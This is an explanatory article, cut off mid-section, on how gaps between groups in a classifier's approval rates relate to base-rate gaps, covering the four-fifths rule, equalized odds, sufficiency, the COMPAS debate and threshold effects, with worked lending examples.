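# Disparate impact and base-rate differences: how group gaps in a classifier's decisions relate to gaps in the data

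## What are base rates, selection rates and disparate impact?

Lenders, employers, courts and welfare agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, release before trial or a place on a training course. Such a model uses records of past cases to estimate how likely a certain outcome is for a new person, and a rule turns the estimate into a yes or a no. The model and the rule together make up a classifier. In the records, the outcome is often more common in one group than in another (men and women, for example, or citizens and foreigners), and the share of yes decisions then often differs between the two groups as well. Researchers in algorithmic fairness have asked how the gap in the decisions depends on the gap in the records. The two gaps can differ in size and even in direction.

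### Two hundred loan applicants

The example below uses invented counts for two groups, A and B, of 100 loan applicants each. The positive outcome is that the applicant repays, and the positive decision is that the lender approves the loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays (true positives) | 56 | 30 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false negatives) | 14 | 20 |
| Approved, defaults (false positives) | 9 | 10 |
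| Refused, would have defaulted (true negatives) | 21 | 40 |
| Base rate | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Selection rate | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The base rate, written p, is the share of a group whose recorded outcome is positive. In group A that is 56 + 14 = 70 applicants out of 100. The selection rate, written s, is the share of a group that the classifier gives the positive decision. In group A that is 56 + 9 = 65 out of 100. By convention, A is the group with the higher base rate, and the base-rate gap is A's base rate minus B's, here 0.20.

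The true positive rate is the share of people with the positive outcome whom the classifier selects, which in group A is 56 of the 70 repayers. The false positive rate is the share of people with the negative outcome whom it selects, which in group A is 9 of the 30 defaulters. This classifier does not satisfy equalized odds, which requires both rates to be the same in the two groups.

The share of approved applicants who repay is easily confused with the true positive rate, but its denominator is everyone the lender approved, not everyone who would repay. It is 56 of 65 in group A (86%) and 30 of 40 in group B (75%). Predictive parity requires this share to be equal across groups, so the decisions in the table don't satisfy it. They also fail sufficiency, a stricter condition that additionally requires the share of refused applicants who would have repaid to be equal. That share is 14 of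 35 in group A (40%) and 20 of 60 in group B (33%).

No real lender could fill in such a table, because nobody learns whether an applicant who got no loan would have repaid it. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) call this problem selective labels in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of the field's definitions. A label is the outcome recorded in the data, and it may differ from the construct, which is the quality the decision-maker cares about. For instance, some repayment histories cover only formal banks. These may understate how reliably members of immigrant communities repay, because those communities have historically done more of their lending informally. Similarly, courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their records show whom the police arrested again. A base-rate gap can therefore reflect a gap in behaviour, a gap in recording, or both. The arithmetic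 that links it to the decisions is the same in each case.

### From a score to a decision

The table shows the decisions and leaves out how the lender reached them. Usually there is a score, the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability of a positive outcome. The threshold is the value at or above which the decision is positive. If v stands for everything the lender knows about an applicant, f(v) for the score and c for the threshold, then

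decision = 1 if f(v) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

A threshold of 0.5 is common, and *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) uses it in its definitions. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan would want a higher threshold.

A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, a share v of the members with score v have the positive outcome. For example, among applicants with a score of 0.7, 70% repay in both group A and group B. Calibration does not depend on the approval threshold, so a lender can use the same perfectly calibrated score to approve nearly everyone or nearly no one.

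A group-aware model has group membership among its inputs, and a group-blind model does not. (Höltgen and Oliver call these "aware" and "unaware", and leaving the group out is known as "fairness through unawareness".) A group-blind model gives the same score to any two applicants who match on all its inputs, but its scores can still reflect group membership. Mitchell and colleagues point out that when there are many inputs, together they may predict group membership very well, and a model can then be calibrated within each group without using the group itself.

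### Difference and ratio

The two usual ways to compare selection rates are a difference and a ratio. The demographic parity gap is the selection rate of group A minus that of group B, which in the loan table is 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25. A classifier satisfies demographic parity when this gap is zero. The disparate-impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, here 0.40 / 0.65, or about 0.62. Neither calculation uses the outcomes, which is part of their appeal because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, the public can often see a disparity in decisions when the outcomes are unknown or badly measured.

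When the demographic parity gap differs from the base-rate gap, the decisions can amplify, shrink or reverse the base-rate gap. In the table, the demographic parity gap of 0.25 is larger than the base-rate gap of 0.20, which is amplification. If the lender had approved 60 people in group A and 45 in group B, the demographic parity gap would have been 0.15, which is shrinkage. With 50 approvals in group A and 55 in group B, it would have been −0.05, which is a reversal because the group that repays more often gets fewer loans.

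Detecting a reversal requires keeping the minus sign, which some software drops. *Common fairness metrics* describes a function in Fairlearn, a widely known open-source toolkit, that returns the absolute difference between the highest and lowest selection rates. Gaps of 0.05 and −0.05 are both reported as 0.05. Höltgen and Oliver subtract in a fixed order, so their figure can be negative.

Difference and ratio can disagree badly. Compare one classifier that approves 90% of group A and 80% of group B with another that approves 15% and 5%:

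| Selection rates | Gap | Ratio | Refusal rates | Ratio of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 0.89 | 10% and 20% | 0.50 |
| 15% and 5% | 10 points | 0.33 | 85% and 95% | 0.89 |

The gap is ten points in both schemes. But a member of group B is eight-ninths as likely to be selected as a member of group A in the generous scheme, and only a third as likely in the strict one. If one counts refusals instead, as in the right-hand columns, the generous scheme looks like the unequal one, because it refuses members of group B twice as often as members of group A. Switching from selections to refusals therefore changes how unequal each scheme looks by the ratio, while the difference only changes sign. The ratio also moves with the threshold, because it depends on how high the selection rates are as well as on the distance between them.

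With more than two groups, analysts usually compare the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates. The textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* trains a model on synthetic hiring data and gets selection rates of about 23% for men, 15% for women and 11% for non-binary applicants. The largest difference is 0.12 and the smallest ratio is 0.48, which means the model selects non-binary applicants less than half as often as men. The chapter also warns that a single summary figure hides which groups it compares and what their selection rates are, so it helps to have the rates too.

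### The four-fifths rule

The ratio's well-known cut-off, 0.8, comes from US employment regulation. In August 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover hiring, promotion and similar decisions. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, the official questions and answers on them, explains the calculation. Each group's selection rate is divided by the highest group's rate, and the result is checked against four-fifths. If an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 black applicants, the selection rates are 60% and 30%, and the ratio is 0.5. The agencies would usually infer "adverse impact", the Guidelines' term for a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages a group.

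The lender in the loan table would also fall short of that standard. With 65 approvals in group A, it would need at least 52 in group B, but it made 40. The rule allows a gap of up to one-fifth of the higher selection rate, which is 18 percentage points when that rate is 90% and only three when it is 15%.

The EEOC describes the rule as a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition", and its own examples depart from it in both directions. In one example, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people nationwide and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so their ratio is about 0.94, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the numbers are large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The conclusion in this case depends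 on whether one compares selection rates or rejection rates, which is a weakness of a rule based only on selection rates.

When few people are hired, a ratio below 0.8 can be weak evidence of adverse impact. If an employer picks 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but four hires are too few to support a finding. In another of the EEOC's examples, the employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. If one of those jobs had gone to a black applicant instead of a white one, the black selection rate would have been higher, at 20% against just under 19%. Under the codified rule (EEOC, 2024), a difference that passes the four-fifths test may still count as adverse impact if the employer's actions discouraged some groups from applying. A larger difference may not count if a special recruiting programme brought in an unusual pool of minority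 or female candidates.

A ratio below 0.8 is therefore a reason to look further, but a higher ratio does not rule out disparate impact. The threshold has no special standing outside US employment law. The Fairlearn project objects that machine learning papers often treat a model as fair once its ratio exceeds 80%, although the rule is not valid for that purpose. The rule's status within US employment law is now also in dispute. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the Guidelines, which contain the rule, are unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to them from its regulations.

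### Two words that change their meaning

In law, a neutral practice has a disparate impact when it disadvantages a protected group, such as a race or sex, more than others. The US Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that such an employment practice can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate, unless the employer can justify it.

Computer scientists borrowed the legal term "disparate impact" and use it in several other ways. Many use it for the ratio of selection rates. Höltgen and Oliver use it for the difference, so a "disparate impact" of 0.05 in their paper means a gap of five percentage points. A reader used to the ratio would think one group was selected at a twentieth of the other's rate. Fairlearn lists the term as another name for demographic parity, which is the absence of a gap. Watkins and Chen (2024) trace the spread of a "disparate impact" metric through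 fairness toolkits and examine the confusion it causes where the legal term already applies. It is safer to keep the phrase for the legal idea and to call the numerical measures the demographic parity gap and the disparate-impact ratio.

"Positive" can also mislead, because for a statistician it only marks which outcome is coded 1. In lending, Mitchell and colleagues code repayment as 1, and the matching decision is to grant the loan. In their pretrial example, re-arrest is coded 1, and the matching decision is to detain. A higher selection rate there means more people in jail, and a false positive is someone the court detains who would not have been re-arrested. To interpret a claim that a model "selects" one group more often, a reader needs to know what it selects people for. Even an approval can do harm, since Mitchell and colleagues note that a loan to someone who cannot repay it may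 damage that person's credit score.

### A running example

A table of counts records only one set of decisions, so it cannot show how the gap would change if the lender were stricter or used a different model. Predicting that change requires knowing how the evidence is distributed within each group, as in the simple example below.

There are two groups of equal size. The base rate is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, so the base-rate gap is 0.2. About each applicant the lender knows one thing besides the group, the result x of a single test. Among people who would repay, x follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Among people who would not, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is again 1. This holds in both groups:

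- x ~ N(1, 1) for people with the positive outcome
- x ~ N(0, 1) for people with the negative outcome

The test is informative but not very good. About 16% of the people who would default do better on it than the average repayer, and about 16% of the people who would repay do worse than the average defaulter. In one sense, the test works the same way for both groups, since repayers' results have the same distribution in both groups, and so do defaulters' results. The groups differ only in their mix of repayers and defaulters, which is enough to make the average result 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B.

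Because repayment is more common in group A, an applicant from A is more likely to repay than an applicant from B with the same result x. A group-aware model can take this into account and will give the two applicants different scores, while a group-blind model uses only x and must give them the same score.

Real data are never this tidy, but the simplification makes the test behave identically in the two groups, so if the gap in decisions differs from the gap in base rates, an unequal test cannot be the cause.

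The lender will not necessarily approve 20 percentage points more of group A than of group B just because their base rates differ by that much. Höltgen and Oliver report that people often assume a similar match for calibrated models, but dispute that it holds for decisions based on such models. Suppose the lender computes a score from the test result, with or without the group, and approves everyone at or above some threshold. When is the demographic parity gap equal to 0.2, when is it larger, and when is it smaller?

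## How is a classifier's gap tied to the gap in the data?

A lender who made no mistakes would approve exactly the applicants who repay, 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so the demographic parity gap would be 0.2, the same as the gap in the data. Mistakes raise or lower the gap by an amount that depends on which mistakes the lender makes in each group. Counting these mistakes gives an exact formula for the gap, which holds for any classifier, whether a statistical model, a loan officer or a coin toss makes the decisions.

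### Counting the mistakes

Take the table of two hundred loan applicants and express each count as a share of the whole group: TP for true positives, FN for false negatives and FP for false positives. In group A these shares are 0.56, 0.14 and 0.09. The base rate covers everyone who repays or would have repaid, and the selection rate covers everyone the lender approves:

p = TP + FN

s = TP + FP

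True positives appear in both lines, so subtracting one line from the other removes them:

s = p + FP − FN

A group's selection rate is its base rate, plus the share of the group that the classifier selects by mistake, minus the share it rejects by mistake. For group A that is 0.70 + 0.09 − 0.14 = 0.65, and for group B it is 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.40, as in the table.

FP is a fraction of the whole group, while the false positive rate is a fraction of its defaulters. In group A, FP is 0.09 and the false positive rate is 0.30. Two groups can have the same false positive rate and still differ in FP because one has a higher proportion of defaulters.

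Call FP − FN the group's error balance. Writing the formula once for each group and subtracting gives

s_A − s_B = (p_A − p_B) + [(FP_A − FN_A) − (FP_B − FN_B)]

The demographic parity gap equals the base-rate gap plus the difference between the two groups' error balances. In the loan table, the balances are −0.05 for group A and −0.10 for group B. Adding the difference of 0.05 to the base-rate gap of 0.20 gives the demographic parity gap of 0.25.

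So a classifier amplifies the base-rate gap exactly when its error balance is higher in group A than in group B. This can happen even if the classifier is too strict with both groups. The lender in the table rejects more repayers than it accepts defaulters in each group, but it is stricter with group B. If the error balance were higher in group B, the gap would shrink, or reverse if the difference in balances exceeded the base-rate gap. If the balances were equal, the gap would stay the same regardless of how many errors the classifier made.

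All of this holds even if the records are wrong. Suppose a bank recorded some refused applicants in group B as having defaulted elsewhere, then discovers that they repaid. The group's base rate and its share of false negatives rise by the same amount, while its selection rate stays the same. Correcting the labels changes how much of the gap in selection rates counts as error, but not the size of that gap.

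### How far apart can the two gaps be?

A group's error rate is FP + FN, the share of its members about whom the classifier is wrong. The error balance, FP − FN, cannot be further from zero than the error rate. The difference between two error balances therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates:

|(s_A − s_B) − (p_A − p_B)| ≤ (FP_A + FN_A) + (FP_B + FN_B)

If a classifier's error rate is 1% in each group, its demographic parity gap is within two percentage points of the base-rate gap. A classifier that makes no errors has the same gap as the data, so it can satisfy demographic parity only if the groups' base rates are equal.

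The bound is loose for less accurate classifiers. The error rates in the loan table are 0.23 and 0.30, so the gap in approval rates could differ from the 0.20 gap in repayment rates by as much as 0.53. It differs by only 0.05 because most of the mistakes cancel out. If all 23 mistakes in group A were approvals of defaulters and all 30 in group B were refusals of repayers, the lender would approve 93 people in A and 20 in B, a gap of 0.73. If the mistakes ran the other way, it would approve 47 and 80, a gap of −0.33. The accuracy in each group is the same in all of these cases, so one can infer little about the approval gap from accuracy alone.

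*Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018), a comparison of fairness definitions, gives two extreme examples in which half of each group has the positive outcome. In the first, the classifier is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. It selects half of each group, so there is no gap, although all its errors are in one group. In the second, the classifier selects everyone in one group and no one in the other. It is wrong about half of each group, so accuracy is equal, but the gap is 1. This gap reaches the bound because the two groups' error rates add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

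The bound also implies that if two groups have equal selection rates but different base rates, their error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a lower bound of this kind.

### Equalized odds shrinks the gap

Some fairness criteria, such as equalized odds, restrict a classifier's mistakes enough to determine the size of its gap. Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR) in both groups.

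A classifier selects a fraction TPR of the people with the positive outcome, who make up a share p of the group, and a fraction FPR of the rest:

s = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

If both rates are the same in the two groups, the lone FPR drops out when one group's selection rate is subtracted from the other's:

s_A − s_B = (TPR − FPR) × (p_A − p_B)

The multiplier TPR − FPR measures how well the decisions separate people with the positive outcome from people without it. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a coin toss. Because its absolute value never exceeds 1, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds never amplifies the gap in the data. If TPR is below FPR, the multiplier is negative and the gap reverses. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) derives the same relation as a special case of a result about how much predictive information a model's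 inputs can keep.

With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the selection rates are

- group A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56
- group B: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

The gap in selection rates is 0.12, which is 0.6 times the base-rate gap of 0.2. The classifier rejects 20% of repayers in each group, and because group A has a larger share of repayers, these false negatives make up 12% of group A and 8% of group B. It also accepts 20% of defaulters in each group, and because group B has a larger share of defaulters, these false positives make up 8% of group A and 12% of group B. The gap narrows because these equal error rates put A's selection rate below its base rate and B's above its base rate.

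The group-blind lender in the running example has equal true and false positive rates across the two groups, though it didn't aim for them. If its score rises with the test result x, its threshold is equivalent to a single cut-off on x for everyone. Because the test works the same way in both groups, any such cut-off gives them equal rates. A cut-off of 0.5, halfway between the two means, passes 69% of repayers and 31% of defaulters. The demographic parity gap is the difference between those rates times the gap in repayment, which is about 0.38 × 0.2, or 0.077. The gap in approvals is less than two-fifths of the gap in repayment because the test doesn't separate repayers from defaulters very well.

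### What Yeom and Tschantz call disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz turn this observation into a criterion. A model exhibits disparity amplification if the groups differ more in its output than in the construct, the quality the decision-maker actually cares about. Only the sizes of the two gaps matter, so a model that reverses the gap also counts if the reversed gap is larger than the one in the construct. For outputs with more than two categories, they use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares in each category. With two categories, this equals the absolute difference between the groups' shares in either one.

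Yeom and Tschantz prove that if the label matches the construct, a model satisfying equalized odds does not have disparity amplification. With many categories, no single multiplier such as TPR − FPR links the two gaps, so their proof uses a more general argument. Under equalized odds, each outcome leads to each decision with the same probability in both groups. Applying the same probabilities to two different distributions of outcomes can produce distributions of decisions that are closer together, but not further apart.

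The guarantee no longer holds if the label misstates the construct it is meant to measure. Suppose the records show base rates of 0.6 and 0.4 but the true repayment rates are 0.55 and 0.50. The equalized-odds classifier above still produces a gap of 0.12, which is smaller than the recorded gap of 0.20 but more than twice the true gap of 0.05. Yeom and Tschantz prove that this can happen, so their case for equalized odds depends on a "worldview", an assumption about whether to trust the records.

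### Equal predictive values widen it

Equalized odds concerns how the classifier treats people with a given outcome, while other criteria concern the outcomes of people who received a given decision. These other criteria use two shares from the loan table. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected people who have the positive outcome, and the false omission rate (FOR) is the share of rejected people who have it.

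Sufficiency requires both to be equal across groups. Yeom and Tschantz call this pair of requirements "predictive parity".

Everyone with the positive outcome is either among the selected or among the rejected, so

p = s × PPV + (1 − s) × FOR = FOR + s × (PPV − FOR)

This is the earlier equation with p and s in each other's places. If PPV and FOR are the same in both groups, subtracting gives p_A − p_B = (PPV − FOR) × (s_A − s_B), and therefore

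s_A − s_B = (p_A − p_B) / (PPV − FOR)

A classifier is informative if the people it selects have the positive outcome more often than the people it rejects. For such a classifier, PPV − FOR lies between 0 and 1, so dividing the base-rate gap by it never makes the gap smaller. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, a PPV of 0.8 and an FOR of 0.2, the gap in selection rates is 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33.

The table sets this classifier beside the one with equalized odds, for groups of 300 applicants each.

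| | Equalized odds, group A | Equalized odds, group B | Sufficiency, group A | Sufficiency, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 144 | 96 | 160 | 80 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 36 | 24 | 20 | 40 |
| Approved, defaults | 24 | 36 | 40 | 20 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 96 | 144 | 80 | 160 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 44% | 67% | 33% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 89% | 67% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 33% | 11% |
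| PPV | 86% | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| FOR | 27% | 14% | 20% | 20% |

Both classifiers make 60 mistakes in each group, an error rate of 20%, but one classifier's gap between the groups is nearly three times the other's. They differ only in how their mistakes divide between accepted defaulters and rejected repayers. The classifier with sufficiency accepts 40 defaulters and rejects 20 repayers in group A, and it accepts 20 defaulters and rejects 40 repayers in group B. Because repayers are scarcer in group B, the lender must be more selective there to make approved applicants as likely to repay as those from group A.

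The disparate-impact ratio follows a similar pattern. The ratio of the base rates is 0.67, while the disparate-impact ratio is 0.79 under equalized odds and 0.50 under sufficiency. Even the equalized-odds classifier, which shrinks the gap, falls slightly short of the four-fifths threshold.

### No upper limit under sufficiency

Yeom and Tschantz observe that their proof about equalized odds also works with outcomes and decisions swapped. So if the label matches the construct, a model that satisfies their version of predictive parity has a gap in decisions at least as large as the gap in outcomes. They also show that the criterion sets no useful upper limit on this gap, because for any base rates strictly between 0 and 1, some model satisfies it with a gap arbitrarily close to 1.

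Their construction is a classifier that gives the positive decision to nearly everyone in one group and almost no one in the other. The few exceptions ensure that both groups receive some positive and some negative decisions, so PPV and FOR are defined for each. If the base rates are 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and the lender approves 99% of A and 1% of B, solving the equation for p for both groups together gives a shared PPV of 60.2% and a shared FOR of 39.8%. The lender can achieve these figures by selecting at random, with suitable probabilities, among the repayers and among the defaulters in each group. Approved applicants then repay at the same rate in both groups, as refused applicants would have, but the demographic parity gap is 0.98.

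The construction works even when the base rates are equal. PPV and FOR then both equal the common base rate, so the classifier sorts people by group, but its decisions give no information about who will repay.

No lender would deliberately build this model, and the example shows only that a model satisfying sufficiency can have a huge gap, not that such models usually do. By the formula, the gap is large when PPV and FOR are close together. Each group's base rate is a weighted average of PPV and FOR, so both base rates lie between them, and PPV − FOR can't be smaller than the base-rate gap. When it equals the base-rate gap, the demographic parity gap is 1. With a base-rate gap of 0.2, a PPV of 0.9 and an FOR of 0.1, the demographic parity gap is 0.25. As decisions become more informative, it approaches the base-rate gap from above under sufficiency and from below under equalized odds. Less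 informative decisions therefore widen the gap under sufficiency and narrow it under equalized odds.

Yeom and Tschantz conclude that predictive parity is unsuitable for preventing this kind of discrimination. The published version of their paper, *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2021), reaches the same conclusion about calibration, because calibration is not robust to post-processing (later steps that transform a model's output).

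Equal PPV alone does not guarantee amplification or anything else about the gap in approval rates. Suppose the base rates are 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, the lender approves half of each group, and 70% of approved applicants repay in both. PPV is then equal and the gap in approval rates is zero. FOR differs, because half of the refused applicants in group A would have repaid, compared with a tenth in group B. The result that the gap never shrinks requires equal FOR as well as equal PPV.

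### The general case

The lender in the original loan table satisfies none of these criteria. For such classifiers, Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, a study of models trained to withstand manipulated inputs, prove a formula with one term for each source of the gap:

s_A − s_B = p_A × (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A) × (FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

If the lender applied group B's true and false positive rates to group A, it would approve 60% of A's 70 repayers and 20% of A's 30 defaulters, which makes 42 + 6 = 48 people. It actually approves 65. Of those 17 extra approvals, 14 come from A's higher true positive rate and 3 from its higher false positive rate. The remaining difference, between 48 and group B's 40, is the base-rate term, 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.08. The three terms add up to 0.14 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.25.

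An equally valid way to split the gap is to apply group A's error rates to group B, which would give 55 approvals in B instead of 40. The different treatment then accounts for 15 points of the gap and the base rates for 10. Matsui Smola and Smola give both versions, for whole distributions of scores as well as for yes-or-no decisions. The percentage of a gap that base rates "explain" therefore depends on which version is used. In this table, it is 32% with the first split and 40% with the second.

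Under the same formula, very different true and false positive rates can produce the same demographic parity gap. Rivas and Frank prove that when both groups have a base rate of one half and the demographic parity gap is zero, the difference between the groups' true positive rates can take any value from −1 to 1. For instance, a lender would approve 40% of each group if it approved 80% of repayers and no defaulters in one group, and 80% of defaulters and no repayers in the other.

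### Why demographic parity and equalized odds conflict

When base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect classifier can satisfy at most one of demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency, even though each sounds reasonable and a regulator might want all three.

Under equalized odds, the gap between the groups' selection rates is (TPR − FPR) × (p_A − p_B). Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero, so if the base rates p_A and p_B differ, TPR must equal FPR. The classifier then selects people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about repayment.

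A graph makes the same point, as Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show. Put the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. For a group with base rate p, all the combinations that produce a given selection rate s lie on a straight line:

TPR = (1 − 1/p) × FPR + s/p

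The line slopes downwards because a lender who accepts more defaulters must accept fewer repayers to keep the total fixed. Its slope depends on the base rate, so two groups with different base rates have different lines for the same selection rate. The lines cross only at the point on the diagonal where TPR and FPR both equal s, as they would under random selection. Unless both groups are at that point, equal selection rates put them at different points on the graph, so their error rates differ.

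Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with an invented mortgage lender. It has 6,000 applicants from an experienced workforce, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 from a young workforce, of whom a tenth do. The slopes are −2 and −9. Four ways of pre-selecting applicants give the following rates, with the experienced group first:

| | TPR | FPR | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
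| Equalized odds | 70% and 70% | 30% and 30% | 43% and 34% |
| Parity with equal TPR | 70% and 70% | 10% and 26% | 30% and 30% |
| Parity with equal FPR | 45% and 80% | 30% and 30% | 35% and 35% |

Only random choice gives the groups equal values in all three columns. In the second row, the base-rate gap is 23 points and TPR − FPR is 0.4, so the selection rates differ by about 9 points. The last two rows show that a lender can achieve parity and one half of equalized odds (equal TPRs or equal FPRs) if it accepts inequality in the other half.

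Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, therefore recommend examining the base rates before relying on parity. Auditors often look only at selection rates because the true outcomes are unknown, but groups can have equal selection rates and unequal error rates, or the reverse.

### Why sufficiency conflicts with both

Sufficiency and demographic parity cannot both hold when base rates differ, even for a useless classifier. Under sufficiency, the base-rate gap equals (PPV − FOR) × (s_A − s_B), so a zero gap in selection would imply a zero gap in the data. The lender who approved half of each group achieved parity and equal PPV, but FOR differed greatly between the groups.

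For equalized odds and sufficiency, the two multipliers give a short proof. One criterion requires the demographic parity gap to be the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR), and the other requires it to be the base-rate gap divided by (PPV − FOR). Both can be true only if

(TPR − FPR) × (PPV − FOR) = 1

Neither factor can be larger than 1 in size, so either both are 1 or both are −1, which means the classifier is right about everyone or wrong about everyone. In any other case, equalized odds would make the gap in decisions smaller than the base-rate gap and sufficiency would make it larger, so the two can't both hold.

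This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that Black and white defendants labeled high-risk reoffended about equally often. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both could be right, and that given Northpointe's finding, a gap like the one ProPublica reported was unavoidable.

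Her argument uses equal PPV only. The ratio of false positives to true positives can be written in two ways, as (1 − PPV) / PPV or as (1 − p) × FPR divided by p × TPR. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups but p differs, FPR must differ too. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so p/(1 − p) is 1.04 and 0.64. With equal PPV and TPR, FPR would therefore be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also had a higher TPR for Black defendants, which widens the difference. Chouldechova found that a substantial imbalance remained at the higher cut-off for "high risk" that ProPublica's critics preferred.

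This version of the conflict requires only equal PPV, not full sufficiency, so it allows slightly more exceptions. Matsui Smola and Smola show that equal PPV and equalized odds are compatible if the classifier has no false positives or no true positives. For example, a very cautious lender might approve 30% of repayers in each group and no defaulters. Everyone it approves repays, so PPV is 100% in both groups, and the error rates are also equal. But if the base rates of repayment are 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, 51% of the people it refuses in group A would have repaid, compared with 32% in group B, so it still fails sufficiency.

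### The conflict in scores

The same conflict arises when each person gets a probability instead of a yes-or-no decision. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can have three properties at once only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The first is calibration within groups. The other two, called "balance" conditions, are that people with the positive outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that people with the negative outcome do too. These are the counterpart of equalized odds for scores.

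The reason is again a matter of averages. Let m1 be the average score of people with the positive outcome and m0 that of people with the negative outcome, the same in both groups by assumption. A group's overall average is m0 + p × (m1 − m0). Calibration requires the overall average to equal the base rate, so

p = m0 + p × (m1 − m0)

must hold for two different values of p. Subtracting one instance from the other shows that m1 − m0 is 1, which leaves m0 = 0 and m1 = 1. Everyone who will repay has a score of 1, and everyone who will default has a score of 0.

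The equalized-odds classifier in the table of 300 applicants shows what goes wrong in an ordinary case. We can treat its decisions as a pass-or-fail test with the same error rates in both groups. The calibrated score for each result is the share of people in the group with that result who repay, so a pass gets 0.86 in group A and 0.73 in group B, and a fail gets 0.27 and 0.14. Repayers then have an average score of 0.74 in group A and 0.61 in group B, while defaulters average 0.39 and 0.26. Repayers in group B have a lower average score only because fewer people in that group repay. But if the lender gave everyone who passed the same score, it would be too low for group A or too high for group B.

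Requiring only approximate fairness reduces the problem but does not remove it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola show that if a calibrated score's average within each outcome class differs between the groups by at most d, then its average distance from the true outcome, counted as 0 or 1, is at most d divided by the base-rate gap. With a base-rate gap of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.02, the score must be within 0.1 of the true outcome on average, which few real predictions of human behaviour achieve. With a base-rate gap of 0.02, the same tolerance gives a bound of 1, which every score meets.

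## How does moving the decision threshold change the gap?

Counting mistakes explains the gap after a lender has made its decisions. If the lender has a score but hasn't yet chosen a threshold, the mistakes and the gap both depend on which threshold it picks. With the same score and applicants, one threshold can amplify the base-rate gap, another can shrink it and a third can reverse it.

Suppose the score is calibrated within groups, which seems the best case for decisions that mirror the data. Each group's mean score then equals its base rate, as Höltgen and Oliver point out, so groups with base rates of 0.6 and 0.4 have mean scores of 0.6 and 0.4. But a group's approval rate depends only on the share of its members who score at or above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, applicants with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 each add one approval, though the second adds almost twice as much to the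 group's mean.

### From 49% and 51% to none and all

*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an extreme example. A company is about to automate its hiring with a model that has only each applicant's gender to go on. In the company's past records, 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants got the job, so the best possible score is 0.51 for every man and 0.49 for every woman. If the company hires everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women. The threshold turns a gap of two percentage points in the records into a gap of 100 points in the decisions, even though the score is perfectly calibrated and no other rule based on gender alone would match the records more often.

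To measure what the threshold adds, Plecko and Bareinboim define the margin complement, which is a person's decision (1 or 0) minus that person's score:

M = decision − score

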